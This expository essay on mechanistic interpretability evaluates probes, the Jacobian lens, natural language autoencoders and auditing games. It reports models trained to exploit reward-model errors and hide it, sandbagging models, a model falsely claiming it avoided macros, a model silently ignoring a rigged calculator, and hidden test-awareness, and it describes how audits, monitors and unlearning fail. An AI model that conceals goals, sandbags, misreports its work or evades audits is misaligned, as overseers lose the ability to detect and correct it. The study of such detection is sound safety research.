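Probes are vulnerable to the same mistake. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a simple statistical test for them. The researcher applies the method to the trained network and to N randomised copies, and counts the copies, k, that score at least as well as the trained network. Then

p = (1 + k) / (N + 1)

If 3 of 100 random copies do at least as well, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the test needs at least roughly 20 copies to reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

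In BERT, a language model from 2018, probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing at every layer. But they didn't do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. Probes for parts of speech did, but only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain information about grammar, because much of it is already in the words and survives being passed through random layers.

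The conclusion from this comparison depends on which parts of the model the researcher randomises. In a test on Pythia-160m, researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers after them. They then used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation, and probes after the random layers explained about 38%. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, so those layers add some geographical information beyond what the embeddings contain. A researcher who compared the probe only with random guessing would have wrongly attributed all of the geographical information to the layers.

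### Which tests would catch these errors?

Random networks are mainly a control for claims on rung 1 of the ladder, that a researcher can read some information from the activations. They show whether the information comes from training or would be there anyway. For claims that a circuit is necessary (rung 3), the corresponding control is to ablate random parts of the same number and type, as Li and Subramani did. Their results show that a circuit can pass this control without being specific to its task, so a researcher also has to measure how much ablating the circuit damages other tasks.

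Barez and colleagues define a circuit's specificity as the effect of ablating it on the target behaviour, divided by the sum of the effects on all the behaviours tested, including the target. If ablation lowers the target score by 2.0 and two other scores by 0.3 and 0.2, specificity is 2.0 / 2.5, or 0.8. If ablation lowered the target score and five others equally, specificity would be 1/6, or about 0.17. The value depends on which other behaviours the researcher thinks to test.

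Barez and colleagues want researchers to report results on five dimensions, one of which includes specificity. The last column shows which claim on the ladder each dimension can support.

| Dimension | What it tests | Example of a measure | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether estimated effects match real ones | Correlation between estimates and ablations | 2 |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the parts account for | Share of prompts on which ablating them has a clear effect | 3 |
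| Stability | Whether the result survives changes that shouldn't matter | Overlap between circuits from repeated searches | 3 |
| Causal validity | Whether the parts are necessary, sufficient and specific | Damage compared with random sets of parts | 3 |
| Human interpretability | Whether the explanation helps people | Gain in accuracy when they predict new outputs | 4 |

These measures could reveal some of the errors above. The share of prompts on which a circuit has an effect would expose a circuit that works only on average. Stability would expose the sensitivity that Miller and colleagues found. Barez and colleagues measure stability as the gap between the highest and lowest scores divided by the average score. If three reasonable ablation methods gave the same circuit scores of 0.60, 0.87 and 1.20, the result would be 0.60 / 0.89, or 0.67, and a reader would know not to rely on the score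 of 0.87.

Stability also comes closest to detecting rival explanations. When Chen and colleagues repeated their search 20 times without any penalty for overlap, the circuits averaged 987 connections but had only 20 in common, so they would clearly have failed a stability test. However, some search methods return the same circuit whenever they run on the same prompts, so they would look perfectly stable even if a very different circuit worked equally well. None of the five dimensions requires researchers to look for such an alternative.

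Barez and colleagues acknowledge that testing all five would take considerable resources and that any threshold for success is somewhat arbitrary. They add that circuits are rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once. The framework is a proposal for reporting results and doesn't show that existing explanations would pass.

A shared benchmark gives researchers less freedom to choose their own tests. Aaron Mueller and colleagues released the best known one, MIB (the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark), in 2025. It sets common tasks for finding circuits and for locating the variables that a model uses, and it combines faithfulness scores across tasks and settings. Researchers can therefore compare search methods without wondering whether one did better because of an easier ablation. Results on MIB support claims on rung 3 for the benchmark's own prompts.

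Chen and colleagues object that MIB rewards the smallest circuit that performs well, as if a smaller circuit were closer to the one true mechanism. The example with A and B shows why that assumption is risky. The objection applies to what people conclude from a high score, since two very different circuits could both score well. MIB is still useful for showing that one method finds more faithful circuits than another at the same circuit size.

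Rung 4 requires predictions about new inputs, and it matters a great deal how much those inputs differ from the original ones. Li and Subramani measured accuracy on prompts of the same kind that they hadn't used to find their circuits, which guards against circuits that fit only the original 1,000 examples. Rai and colleagues' variants were a harder test, and in more than two thirds of the pairs at least one circuit failed to carry over. A researcher who claims to have found how a model recalls the contents of boxes should be able to predict whether the explanation will hold for the eighth box and, if it won't, what the model will do.

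None of these tests establishes rung 5, the claim that a model has no mechanism of a certain kind anywhere. Rival circuits make that claim harder to support, because disabling the one researchers found may not disable the others.

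## Can a model's activations be translated into words?

Anyone who traces a circuit still has to work out what each of its parts represents. Two methods Anthropic published in 2026 translate an activation directly into words. The Jacobian lens multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix and produces a ranked list of single tokens. A natural language autoencoder uses one language model to write a short description of the activation and another to rebuild the activation from that description. The descriptions are far more detailed than the lists, but much harder to verify.

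### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix, W_U, before the last layer. If h is the residual stream at a middle layer,

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling. This ranks the whole vocabulary as if the remaining layers did not exist. It works fairly well near the end of the model, where the remaining layers add little. In earlier layers it often returns fragments such as "vah" and "valea", because the model may store a concept there in a different direction from the one that finally produces the word.

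*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the logit lens as useful but often brittle. Its tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, trained to match the model's final prediction. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports that this training target can make the lens show the model's eventual output in place of intermediate steps. On a prompt that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes with "red" by way of "Mars", the tuned lens mostly skips "Mars" and shows "red" from early layers on. In the first third of the model, its advantage over the logit lens came from a constant that it adds to every activation, so it was predicting the output there without using the activation at all.

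The Jacobian lens gets its correction by measuring cause and effect. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here each entry gives the change in one number of the final stream when one number at the middle layer changes slightly. Gurnee and colleagues average these tables:

J = E[∂h_final / ∂h_layer]

The average runs over 1,000 text samples of 128 tokens, over every position in them, and over the effects on that position and all later ones. (For Sonnet 4.5 they stopped one layer short of the end, because including the last layer sometimes added noise.) The readout is then

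Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J h))

so the logit lens is the special case where J changes nothing.

Suppose the stream has only two numbers. The unembedding row for "table" is (1, 0) and the row for "spider" is (0, 1). At a middle layer h is (2, 0.5), so the logit lens gives "table" a score of 2 and "spider" a score of 0.5. Suppose also that raising the first number by 1 at this layer typically raises the first final number by 0.2 and the second by 1.5, while raising the second number by 1 raises only the second final number, also by 1. Then J h is (0.4, 3.5), so the Jacobian lens gives "table" a score of 0.4 and "spider" a score of 3.5.

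Averaging matters because an activation can have an effect specific to one text. For example, a representation of a spider raises the probability of "8" in a question about legs, and of other words in other texts. Averaging largely cancels out these specific effects, leaving the general tendency to output "spider". The lens therefore lists words that an activation tends to make the model output, even if the model never outputs them in the current text.

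### Where in the model it works

In Sonnet 4.5, the lens gives meaningful readouts from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. Earlier readouts are mostly noise, and later ones show the next token. In between, the lens often shows intermediate steps. When Claude Opus 4.5 completed "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, the number 21 reached the top of the lens's list about 71% of the way through the layers, and 42 did so about eight percentage points later. 49 reached the top only in the final layers.

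Gurnee and colleagues call the middle range a "workspace", after a neuroscience theory about which information the brain makes available for reasoning and speech. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* accepts that the lens finds something significant whether or not the analogy holds, but warns that it is easy to read too much into an analysis made after the fact.

Most of the evidence for the 38% boundary comes from the lens, so the boundary could be just the point where the lens starts working. Gurnee and colleagues therefore ran a test that didn't use it. They replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation shifted gradually with the mixture. From about 38% onwards, it settled close to one country or the other, so something in the model does change around there.

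Even so, a better lens can read earlier layers, so at least part of the noise there comes from the lens. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* computes the Jacobian with rules like those of RelP, the method Arora and colleagues used to trace neurons. When a prompt asked for the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" on the token "sushi" at layer 2, while the J-lens showed it only at layer 14. Ablating the R-lens's directions for such words also reduced accuracy more than ablating the J-lens's on nearly all the open models tested.

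The J++ lens, which Anthropic described in October 2026, includes the same change and also addresses the very noisy gradients at some text positions, which corrupt the average. It groups the activations at each layer into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each cluster, and combines these into one matrix per layer, using learned weights that mostly discard the clusters with poor readouts. It also filters out tokens that keep appearing for no good reason. In Anthropic's tests, J++ found intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier version. The filtering calls for some caution because removing nonsense makes a list look more coherent whether or not the remaining words are right.

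The lens may also need a fairly large model. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that it ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested, and that using more text for the average barely helped. Some of this is expected, because the Jacobian lens is also worse than the logit lens at predicting Sonnet 4.5's next token. But on GPT-2 it did worse even at the task where its theory predicts it should do better. The R-lens likewise had no advantage in the smallest models. Elie's *J-space, open models* did find similar bands of layers in open models such as Qwen3-1.7B, though an AI agent ran most of the experiments and wrote most of the page.

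### Swapping a spider for an ant

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six kinds of prompt that require a model to work out a known concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the next token. They counted a lens as successful if the concept appeared near the top of its list at any layer. This test is lenient, since the top ten at each of 25 layers gives up to 250 chances, but it is equally lenient for every lens. The Jacobian lens beat the others on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was small for two-step factual questions and large for rhymes, misspelled words, arithmetic and prompts in other languages.

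A word can appear in the list without the model using it, so the more important test is an intervention. Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Each word has its own lens vector, v. Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" vectors the activation contained and exchanged the two amounts. If these were 5 and 1, the new activation would be

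h′ = h − 4 v_spider + 4 v_ant

with everything else unchanged. The model then answered "6".

They repeated this on 50 two-step questions, each time swapping the unspoken step for a random alternative of the same kind. The matching answer became the model's top choice in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answers. This suggests that the animal swap doesn't work just because the "spider" vector already contains some "8", since both swaps should then work at the same depth.

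These swaps don't show that the model relies on the lens vectors in particular, since other directions might represent "spider" just as well. To check, Gurnee and colleagues built a representation of each unspoken concept without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied it. They split this representation into a part made of 25 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part accounted for about 10–15% of the variance, yet swapping it changed the answer to the expected one on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder produced the expected answer on 28%, and on 6% when they also prevented the concept from re-entering the lens directions. This is strong evidence that the model reasons with these directions on such questions.

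The same vector also works in different tasks. After "France" was swapped for "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent when asked for France's. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps (40%) succeeded, and 101 (53%) succeeded at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens before the swap, especially numbers.

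### What a list of words leaves out

The lens has one vector per token, so it can name only concepts with single-token names. "Photosynthesis" appears as "phot", and "blackmail" as "black". Gurnee and colleagues made a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words by averaging activations from passages that stop just before the word. They could use it to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven and to change a composer's nationality from Russian to German. But each word takes a few hundred runs of the model, and the template lens, like the tuned lens, sometimes shows the final answer instead of an intermediate step.

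A list also lacks grammar, so if "user", "assistant" and "lying" all rank highly, a reader can't tell who is lying to whom, or whether the text only mentions a lie.

The model also uses some information that doesn't appear in the lens. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a text with line breaks at the right width, so it must keep track of line length, but no numbers appear in the lens while it does so. Numbers do appear when the model is asked how long a line is, and swapping them changes its answer. Information can also appear in the lens without the model using it for a given task. While the model reads a Spanish passage, "Spanish" is in the lens. Swapping it for "French" makes the model say the passage is French and name Victor Hugo when asked for an author in that language, but the model still writes fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

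Removing the ten strongest lens directions at every position, over a wide range of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero but barely affected multiple-choice exams or sentiment classification. Much of what a model does therefore doesn't depend on these directions, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that the same might be true of a harmful behaviour if training had made it automatic. An empty readout is thus poor evidence that a mechanism is absent.

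### Training a model to describe an activation

A natural language autoencoder can translate an activation into whole sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues build one from two copies of the language model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation into text. The second, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from and turns the text back into an activation.

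Untrained copies produce nonsense, because the verbalizer has never seen a middle-layer activation where a word's embedding should be. The researchers therefore start with examples. Claude Opus 4.5 reads a piece of text and summarises what a language model would be attending to at its end. The verbalizer learns to produce this summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. The main training then repeats these steps:

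1. Record an activation h from one layer of the target model and scale it to length 1.
2. Put h into the verbalizer's prompt in place of one token's embedding, and sample several descriptions.
3. Give each description to the reconstructor, which sees neither h nor the original text, and get its estimate ĥ.
4. Compute the error ‖h − ĥ‖².
5. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the error, and use reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer favour descriptions that led to small errors.

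A further penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to its starting style. The researchers report the share of variation that the reconstruction explains:

score = 1 − (average error) / (average error of always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder's error is 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Training on the starting examples alone typically gave a score of 0.3–0.4, and full training reached 0.6–0.8. Full training took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips for the open model Gemma-3-27B.

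### Why a good reconstruction can come with a false description

The reconstruction error doesn't measure whether the descriptions are true. The two networks could develop a private code, in which odd word choices carry information that no human reader would notice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so a private code can't carry much of the information they depend on.

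A subtler problem is that the verbalizer could copy the input. The reconstructor starts as a copy of the target model's early layers, so if the verbalizer quoted the whole text, the reconstructor could run it through those layers and recover the activation almost perfectly. The description would be accurate but would reveal nothing about how the model interpreted the text. Descriptions are under 500 tokens, so the verbalizer can't copy the many texts that are longer, but it does sometimes quote sentences word for word.

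A false statement can improve the reconstruction. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer falsely claimed that it mentioned a particular source, but the claim still pointed the reconstructor to the right subject. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, removing true ones worsened the reconstruction most on average, but removing false ones on a related subject worsened it more than removing unrelated ones.

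The verbalizers made false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat throughout training. Claims about general themes were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable than others. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sensibly advise people to read the descriptions for repeated themes. But they could check these patterns only for claims about the text, which can be compared with the text itself. The interesting claims, about what the model suspects or intends, can't be checked this way.

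Results were more encouraging on five tasks with known answers, such as inferring a user's gender or occupation, where the descriptions became more informative as training went on. Some gains were small, such as the Claude Opus 4.6 version's rise from 83% to 86% on a classification task.

### Reading the activation or guessing the text?

Suppose a model reads emails which reveal that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, and a verbalizer describes one of the model's activations as suspicion of a test. The verbalizer may have found this suspicion in the activation, or it may have worked out roughly what the emails said, thought the story looked staged, as any reader might, and attributed its own thought to the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could in principle make such inferences, because it is itself a capable language model.

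The starting examples make this more likely because Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them from the text alone, without access to any activations. The verbalizer therefore first learns to produce a plausible account of what a model might represent internally when it processes a given text. Later training corrects that account only where doing so improves the reconstruction.

The risk is greater for activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer a researcher's question about an activation, because the question suggests an answer. An oracle asked whether a model thinks its user is Russian can produce a reasonable guess without using the activation much. One common training method has oracles reproduce the tokens just before the activation. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiments, oracles with a lot of this training sometimes tried to reproduce the text instead of answering the question.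 Rewording a question shifted scores by up to ten points in either direction. When asked to explain a model's answer about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented a story about memorable brand names. Earlier researchers had also reported sensitivity to wording and confident inventions. These examples show that the failure happens, but not what share of an oracle's correct answers are guesses.

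The Jacobian lens is much less exposed to this objection, because multiplying by a fixed matrix can't produce a made-up explanation. It could still pick up a word because the word is in the text, so Gurnee and colleagues chose concepts that were not. They also put different questions before the same passage. When the model was asked what part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared in the lens at three positions in the passage. When it was asked for the next word, it supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" never appeared in the lens.

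The most obvious control for a describing model is to give another model the text without the activation and ask it the same questions. The describing model's answers are evidence that it reads the activation only if they are better than the second model's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect a model with the full text to score highly on all five of their tasks, and they use the tasks only to compare autoencoders, so the scores can't settle the objection.

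Another control keeps the prompt the same and changes the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Opus 4.6 towards or away from the idea that it was being tested, and the descriptions mentioned testing more or less often accordingly. This happened even on exam questions where the model never mentioned testing. So the verbalizer can detect a signal that researchers have added, though one that arises without steering might be weaker or take a different form. Their other two checks compared tests with ordinary use and made test prompts more realistic. Both changed the text, so a verbalizer that only guessed from the prompt's content could have passed them.

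Causal checks help only if they test the description itself. Given the couplet that Lindsey and colleagues had used, which opens "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the verbalizer produced a description in which Opus 4.6 planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes, although the steering worked only about half the time. This shows that the reconstructor connects words to directions that affect the model's output, but it is weaker evidence that the original description was read from the activation. Anyone who sees the line about the carrot can guess "rabbit", and the added vector might have produced the new rhymes even if the description was such a guess.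 A stricter test, which replaced the activation outright with the edited reconstruction, had no effect on Opus 4.6, though it worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning.

The best evidence that descriptions of activations reflect what the activations contain comes from claims that the preceding text could not have suggested. During an audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five conversations in which an early version of Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in another language. That language appeared in the descriptions well before the answer began, often before any plausible clue in the prompt, while other foreign languages almost never appeared. The researchers then found a likely cause in the training data, which included prompts that had been translated into English with replies still in the original language.

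Even here, the verbalizer might have been guessing. Anthropic typically builds these verbalizers from early versions of its Claude models, so this one might have had the same fault and produced "Russian" from the same faint cues. A verbalizer built from a version without the faulty data would test this. The same doubt applies to an exercise with a model trained to hide an objective. The verbalizer began as a copy of that model, so its own weights could have supplied the objective. However, explanations from autoencoders trained on a later layer never mentioned the idea behind the objective. If the explanations had come only from the verbalizers' own weights, the choice of layer should have made little difference.

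## Does looking inside find problems that testing from outside misses?

Claims about what a model suspects or intends are hard to check, so researchers sometimes plant a known flaw. In an auditing game, they train a model to have a bad habit or a hidden goal, then see which investigators can find the flaw without being told what it is. If some investigators can read the model's activations while others can only send prompts and read the replies, comparing their results gives an estimate of how much internal access helps.

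The more the groups differ in anything besides internal access, the less reliable the estimate is. Investigators with internal access often also get the training data or an earlier version of the model to compare with, and either could explain their success. For a fair comparison, the group testing from outside must also be able to choose its own prompts and follow up on odd replies.

### A model trained to exploit its graders

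*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues, describes the best-known game of this kind, which Anthropic ran in 2025. Developers commonly train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that scores replies roughly as a human rater would. Reward models make systematic errors, and the goal planted in the model was to exploit them.

The researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on text that included documents about an invented University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. These ranged from harmless ones, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, to harmful ones, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal that it was doing so. The model also acted on preferences left out of that second round,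 which suggests that it had learned a general goal and not just 47 separate habits.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. The three that had the model's weights and training data found the goal. The fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not find it.

Internal access may not explain the successful teams' results, because they could also search the training data, which contained the invented study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who reused the model in 2026, concluded that earlier successes with it had depended crucially on the data. In an earlier experiment, AI agents acting as investigators succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented study, so the autoencoder may have been little more than a way to search the documents. The game does show that a team limited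 to conversation can miss a planted goal, but there was only one such team, and it may have been unlucky.

### Agents that read descriptions of activations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues separated the two kinds of access. They built an investigator agent on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it didn't know about the 2025 game. They gave the agent different combinations of four tools: conversation with the model, a search of the training data, a sparse autoencoder, and a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in sentences. They trained both autoencoders on general text that did not include the invented study.

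To win, an agent had to report that the model knew its habits exploited documented errors in reward models, not just notice a habit such as adding chocolate.

Agents with the natural language autoencoder sometimes won without any training data. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, read the descriptions of the activations behind the reply, and found mentions of known reward model biases. According to the website Noqta, such agents identified the hidden motivation 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for the baselines.

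This is better evidence that internal access helps than the 2025 game, because the training data can't explain the difference. The success rate is still low. If the audit were run ten times, and each run independently had a 13% chance of success, at least one report would be correct about 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰). But someone auditing a real model would have no known answer to check the reports against.

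The result also depends on what counts as proof. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports with a rubric adapted from the earlier experiment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues thought the old rubric gave too little credit to evidence from model internals, so they added a clause that credited it. They then adjusted the rubric until its grades matched theirs on 22 reports, and froze it before grading all the runs. This seems reasonable, but it means the people who built the tool also decided how much its evidence should count.

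The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help in any combination. It had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The natural language autoencoder didn't significantly increase the number of habits that agents found, but it helped them work out the cause.

Agents that could search the documents from the first stage of training typed in "reward model", found the invented study almost immediately, and gained nothing from the autoencoder. They did worse when they could also search the data from the later stage, because they spent most of their effort there. A developer with good records of its training data may therefore need internal access less than someone who has only the weights, such as a company that has downloaded an open model.

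Activation oracles, which answer questions about an activation, are harder to use in an open-ended audit because the investigator has to know what to ask. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that answered English prompts in Russian. They found it hard to imagine a question that would have revealed that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker.

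### Sixty-eight models, most with something to hide

In the second part of their work on neurons, Shone and Dunlap tested a much wider range of flaws than a single planted goal. They used 68 LoRA adapters (small add-ons that change how a model behaves), of which 58 had a hidden behaviour and 10 were clean, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). The behaviours included false beliefs, exploiting flawed rewards and assuming the user's gender. Some adapters made a model give hints about a secret word but never say it, even after somebody guessed it.

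Claude Opus 5.5 audited the models without any information about their training. It audited each of the 58 flawed models three times with each of three sets of evidence, for 174 audits per set.

| Evidence available to the auditor | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | 40% |
| Outputs, plus steering along the main direction in which finetuning had changed the model | 61% |
| All of the above, plus readings of neurons | 75% |

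More than half of the improvement came before the auditor saw any neurons. The steering also requires the weights, so it counts as internal access, but it doesn't involve interpreting individual parts. Neuron readings then added 14 percentage points, or about 24 audits.

One adapter made a model bring up Israeli food only when the year was 2027. None of the audit's prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs, yet the auditor with neuron readings identified it all three times. An outside tester who was free to try future dates might have found this trigger, but no tester can try every word, date and combination of the two that could be a trigger.

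Neuron readings help here because Shone and Dunlap compare each neuron in the modified model with the same neuron in the original. This removes what the two models share, and most of the remaining difference comes from the finetuning. Finetuning also seems to reuse neurons that already had a function, so descriptions of those neurons written for the original model still apply. An investigator who has only the modified model can't compare the two.

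The percentages cover only models that had a flaw to find. False alarms matter as much in practice, because an auditor that reports a flaw in every model would waste a lot of time on clean ones. The judge was also Claude Opus 5.5, although it had a description of each model's training to grade against.

### Known problems and labelled examples

Unlike an audit, which looks for a flaw that nobody has described yet, a monitor looks for a known problem in a large amount of text. The simplest methods have usually worked best for monitoring. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons to detect harmful text, which required no training. These neurons generally did better than keyword search or a search for similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

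Google DeepMind had reached a similar result for sparse autoencoders in 2025. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training set. A simple probe on the residual stream was almost perfect. A probe limited to one autoencoder feature did badly. A probe using about 20 features fitted the training examples but did distinctly worse than the simple probe on unfamiliar kinds of prompt.

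Part of the reason is that an autoencoder doesn't rebuild the activation exactly. If x is the activation, x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction and w is the direction that the probe reads, then

w · x = w · x̂ + w · (x − x̂)

A probe on an autoencoder's reconstruction has no access to the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. If that part contains information about harmful intent, the probe cannot recover it, whichever features it uses. Smith and colleagues found that probes on reconstructions did worse on unfamiliar prompts than probes on the original activations, so the autoencoder had discarded something useful. Training autoencoders on chat data narrowed the gap but did not close it, and the team afterwards gave the method lower priority.

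Probes also read activations, so these results are not a defeat for interpretability, though they are sometimes read as one. The results show that a tool trained for one task tends to beat a general inventory of features at that task. The inventory is still useful when a concern is new and nobody has labelled any examples.

This evidence also does not show that internal access catches harmful text that testing from outside would miss. A second language model can read the text and judge it. A probe's practical advantage is that it adds very little computation, since the model has already produced the activations.

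Shone and Dunlap also steered models by adding neurons' output vectors, which changed behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Prompts can change behaviour too, so matching trained steering vectors doesn't show that steering with a neuron achieves more than a good prompt. Steering has also failed at a task where prompts are of little use. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off planted backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They steered along a direction taken from a probe that Anthropic had proposed for catching such models, and it worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the backdoor's trigger worked better, but a user who already knew the trigger would have little need for steering.

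### What unlearning leaves behind

Unlearning is extra training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, such as how to attack computer systems. Developers often check the result with multiple-choice questions. If each question has four options, guessing would score about 25%, so a score near that looks like success.

Shone and Dunlap tested 23 unlearned models on WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. They asked each model to choose a letter, and also removed the letters and compared the probabilities the model gave to the full text of each answer. Suppose a model chooses each letter 25% of the time, but gives the text of the right answer a probability of 0.004 and the text of each wrong answer 0.001. The model would appear to be guessing on the letter test, but the text comparison shows that it still favours the right answer over each wrong one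 by four to one.

By this measure, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

The comparison uses only the model's output probabilities, so the most important result in a study of neurons came from a better outside test, which anyone who can see those probabilities could run. Other studies have also found problems through outside tests. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Hughes, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research study in which changed questions and strategic prompts exposed information that standard tests suggested a model had forgotten. The best recovery rate was 84.3%, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).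 In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the supposedly deleted facts and tested them on others that couldn't be inferred from the first set. Accuracy recovered to 88% of its original level, according to 凤凰网.

Looking inside explained how the hiding works. In some models, text about cybersecurity acts like a backdoor trigger and disrupts the computation that follows. The methods that looked most successful on the letter test tended to work this way. Four other methods (gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR) seem to suppress the answer near the output, after it has formed in the middle layers. They increase the activations of neurons that respond to all text, usually by a factor of 3 to 50, and by a factor of several hundred with TAR.

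Shone and Dunlap tested the explanation by undoing the damage. Two further methods, K-FADE and CUT, shift the activations in a consistent direction whenever the model reads a cybersecurity question. If u is that direction, with length 1, then removing it from an activation h leaves

h′ = h − (u · h) u

This raised the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first, from 32–47% to 72–84%. A single direction can't contain the answers to hundreds of different questions, so the facts must have survived elsewhere in the model. In several models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier behaviour brought back some of the suppressed answers.

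Outside tests don't show a developer whether a low score depends on one direction or a few dozen neurons, and a score that does is easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights. The nine models that did better on the text comparison may have lost the knowledge, or it may only be hidden more thoroughly, and these experiments can't establish that it is gone.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

So far, auditing is the only one of these uses in which investigators with access to a model's internals have clearly outperformed those who had only its outputs. They were looking for flaws that someone had planted, so how well the result applies to real audits depends on how closely planted flaws resemble those that arise on their own.

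Planted behaviours are in some respects easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training. The invented Oxford study gave the model a name and a description for its habit, and the winning agents found that description in its activations. Sometimes the autoencoder's output even included the study's name. A model that had learned to please its graders over months of ordinary training might have no such concept, so a tool that puts activations into words would reveal less. A LoRA adapter also changes a model in a few specific ways. A company could compare a finished model with an earlier version in the same way, but the behaviour would be one of thousands of differences, nearly all of them intended.

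In other respects planted flaws may be harder to find, because researchers often train the model to conceal them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), for example, a red team trained some of five models to underperform on purpose, and a blue team tried to identify which ones. Outside tests failed because the models imitated a weaker model convincingly. Methods that read internals looked more promising at first, but behaviours the red team had trained into the models defeated these methods too.

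With natural flaws, researchers have mostly noticed the odd behaviour first and found the internal explanation afterwards. In one test of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, a habit that an automated behavioural audit had already found. Descriptions of the activations suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that, and an attribution graph supported this explanation. The descriptions mentioned deception only when the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that it had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive.

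In training, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a script, used one anyway, and added a line declaring that it had used none. Anyone who read the script could have caught this. Examining the model's activations also pointed to a likely motive, because descriptions of them referred to misleading a grader.

A model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested is the best candidate for a natural problem that outside testing misses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. Only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions counted, and both were conversations about designing tests. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing.

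On an evaluation that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the result was reversed, and the model wrote about being tested more often than the descriptions mentioned it. A sample of fifty tokens out of several thousand will often miss the relevant sentences. But even the descriptions of tokens right beside those sentences didn't mention a test, so the internal method missed something visible in the text. Describing every token would be impractical for many agent transcripts, which exceed the limit of around ten thousand tokens given by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues.

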